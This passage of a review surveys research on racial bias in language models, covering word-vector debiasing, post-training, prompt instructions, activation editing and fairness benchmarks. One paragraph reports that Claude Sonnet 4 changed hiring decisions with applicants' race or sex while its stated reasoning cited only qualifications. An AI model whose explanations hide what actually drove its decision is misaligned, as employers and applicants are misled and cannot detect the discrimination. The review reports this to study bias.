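Gonen and Goldberg tested only gender, but Manzini and colleagues repeated one of their checks on the multi-group method and found that words with similar biases still clustered together. Removing more directions weakened this clustering. Trhlik and colleagues tried a related method on three BERT-type models, repeatedly removing whatever direction allowed a simple classifier to detect race. This did not reduce the models' overall bias, and it harmed their language ability. Using the same procedure for gender did reduce overall bias.

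### Post-training and prompts

Post-training leaves many of a model's underlying preferences nearly unchanged, but it strongly affects what a chatbot will say openly. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Some prompts asked directly whether the model agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and a revolver. Others asked it to match "black" and "white" with a revolver and a wallet.

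| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers to direct questions | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| "Black" matched with the negative item | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training increased implicit bias, but the post-trained model's 91.4% on the matching task is weak evidence about how it treats Black people, because the model seems to read "black" as a colour unless something suggests otherwise. When the prompt made clear that the words meant colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as in the ordinary test. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it was 38.5%, a lean in the opposite direction, since 50% means no preference.

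Sun and colleagues found signs of this inside a smaller Llama model too. They argue that a model that doesn't register race fails to apply its safeguards. To test this, they took the model's internal values for "black" and "white" from a phrase explicitly about race and inserted them into the matching task. Strengthening the racial meaning in this way reduced the biased share from 97.3% to 71.2%, though perhaps only because it moved the model away from the colour meaning.

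Post-training can also target equal treatment directly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a program that swaps the words "black" and "white" in every response the model produces during training. The program takes little compute, but it does not change names or indirect signs of race, so a model trained this way could still respond differently to Jamal and Greg. It also changes words that refer to bystanders.

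Name bias persists in recent models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models that run on a user's own computer to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two first names. Over 300,000 answers, the models tended to prefer names that are more common among white people. Race had a smaller effect than gender, age or the popularity of the name.

Companies that cannot retrain a model often instruct it not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that four such instructions brought racial gaps in hiring decisions close to zero in simple tests. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points despite the same instructions. For Mistral Small 24B, the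 gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

Every racial gap favoured Black candidates, as did the hireability ratings in Törnberg's study. Removing all the language about diversity from one company's description did not eliminate the gap. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex, and an employer reading it would have seen only ordinary remarks about qualifications.

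Results for dialect also vary between models. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) compared responses to African American English and Standard American English, using another model to rate bias from 1 to 10. Assigning the model a role in the prompt narrowed the gap between the dialects from 2.03 to 0.67 for Claude Haiku, but widened it from 1.19 to 1.47 for Llama 3.2. Instructions to reason step by step also made Llama 3.2 worse. A company therefore needs to retest a prompt that works for one model before using it with another.

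Deleting names from applications is another common precaution, but other details can reveal race. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni group, models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which nine open models could detect demographic identity from the writing in résumés without names. It also cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, using 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of a bias depended on how the prompt signalled the group.

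### Editing a model while it runs

Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the model's internal values. They had the model read invented texts about Black and White people, averaged its internal vectors for each group and took the difference as the direction for race. Whenever the model then processed an application, a program changed each internal vector **v** to

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*) **u**

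where **u** is the direction for race, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If the texts about Black people average 1 along this direction and those about White people average 3, the edit sets every vector to 2. The model can then no longer read the applicant's race from that direction.

Editing four open models shrank gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. It also lowered their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

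Karvonen and Marks tested decisions rather than the positions of words, so Gonen and Goldberg's objection to removing directions from word vectors may not apply to this similar method. They derived the direction from explicit statements of race and from names, but removing it also reduced the bias caused by college names, which makes it less likely that the edit only improved results on one test. The method requires access to the model's internal values, which customers of a commercial chatbot usually don't have, and the experiment covered only Black and White candidates. Voria and colleagues had a similar aim when they switched off stereotype-related units in BERT models.

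### Equal treatment and accurate facts

Most of these remedies are meant to produce the same output whichever group a text mentions. That suits a hiring decision, but some questions have different correct answers for different groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing shop that forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads. Under US law, the shop may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats all groups identically.

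They wrote 16,000 questions. In half of them, the correct answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it does not. Two scores summarise the results:

difference awareness = *A* / (all questions where the groups differ)

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *F*)

*A* is the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group, and *F* is the number on which it picks one out even though the groups should be treated alike. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they should be treated alike. If it always picks out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is a difference, its difference awareness is 1 but its contextual awareness is 0.5.

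Two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on tests of difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently when appropriate. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when the prompt told it to be fair, it said that neither sex was overrepresented.

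In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether the difference between the groups mattered before answering. This two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Supplying the correct first decision did not always improve the final answer, so the first step did not account for all the remaining errors.

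Zhang and colleagues used only questions about values. One is whether colleges and universities should try to recruit more Black American teachers, and the benchmark counts "yes" as correct because Black Americans are underrepresented in those jobs. Many people would disagree, so a higher score partly measures agreement with the benchmark's position on affirmative action. Wrong answers to the factual questions in Wang and colleagues' set are better evidence that a remedy has damaged a model's knowledge.

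A model trained on news should be able to report that the police arrest Black people at a higher rate, and that discrimination may contribute to this, without rating an applicant lower for being called Jamal. Swapping groups throughout a corpus weakens facts and prejudices alike. The extra penalty that Huang and colleagues use could also make a model write about Libya's civil war as if it were good news. Changes limited to a particular decision carry less of this risk. Karvonen and Marks's edit works while the model runs, so a company could switch it on to screen applicants and off for questions about discrimination.

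### Documenting the corpus

Researchers need access to a corpus to swap names or reweight articles in it. Trhlik and colleagues wanted to compare their small corpus with the one used for BERT, but the original was unavailable, so they had to build a substitute from Wikipedia and a new collection of online books.

A list of sources is not enough, because it does not show how much of a corpus is toxic or how often it mentions a particular group. The small corpus came largely from children's books and speech to children, yet 3.12% of its sentences were toxic, compared with 0.95% in the substitute for BERT's corpus. Words relating to Muslims were four times as frequent in the BERT substitute as in the small corpus.

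The most useful figures developers could publish about ethnic bias from news would be the share of passages naming a group that come from news, and the share of those passages that mention crime, both in news and elsewhere. With these figures for Somalis, for example, outsiders could calculate whether removing news would weaken or strengthen the association with crime. Even the Pile's documentation does not allow this, because it does not separate news from other web pages. Developers could also list the newspapers and years in the corpus.

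Such figures would let outsiders check a claim that news caused a bias, which they can rarely do now, but would not change the model itself.

### What publishers and newsrooms can change

Newsrooms can try to reduce bias before any text reaches a developer, but the evidence that this would work is indirect, because the training experiments changed the selection or wording of existing articles rather than the way journalists report.

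Newspapers could adopt a consistent rule for mentioning a suspect's origin. Hestermann found that when German newspapers mention it, the suspect usually has foreign roots. If editors also identified German suspects, the word "German" would appear near crime more often in a model's training text. If they left out origin, a model could learn about it only from names. Neither rule would make coverage fully match the police figures, because, as Loecher pointed out, national newspapers also choose unusual crimes to report.

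More coverage of a group's ordinary life would also help, but slowly. Suppose the newspaper in the imaginary archive starts to cover group B as it covers everyone else, so that 5% of its new articles about B concern crime. B's crime share will fall from 20% to 10% only after the newspaper publishes 1,000 new articles about B, twice as many as the archive already holds about the group.

Publishers that license their archives could speed this up by labelling each article with its subject and date. A developer could then count each of the 100 old crime articles about B as 0.44 of an article, which would immediately lower the share to 10% without rewriting anything or making a true report false.

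Publishers also decide which developers may use their articles. A carefully edited newspaper may have good commercial reasons to block crawlers, but developers may then replace its coverage of Muslims or immigrants with articles from outlets that portray them worse.
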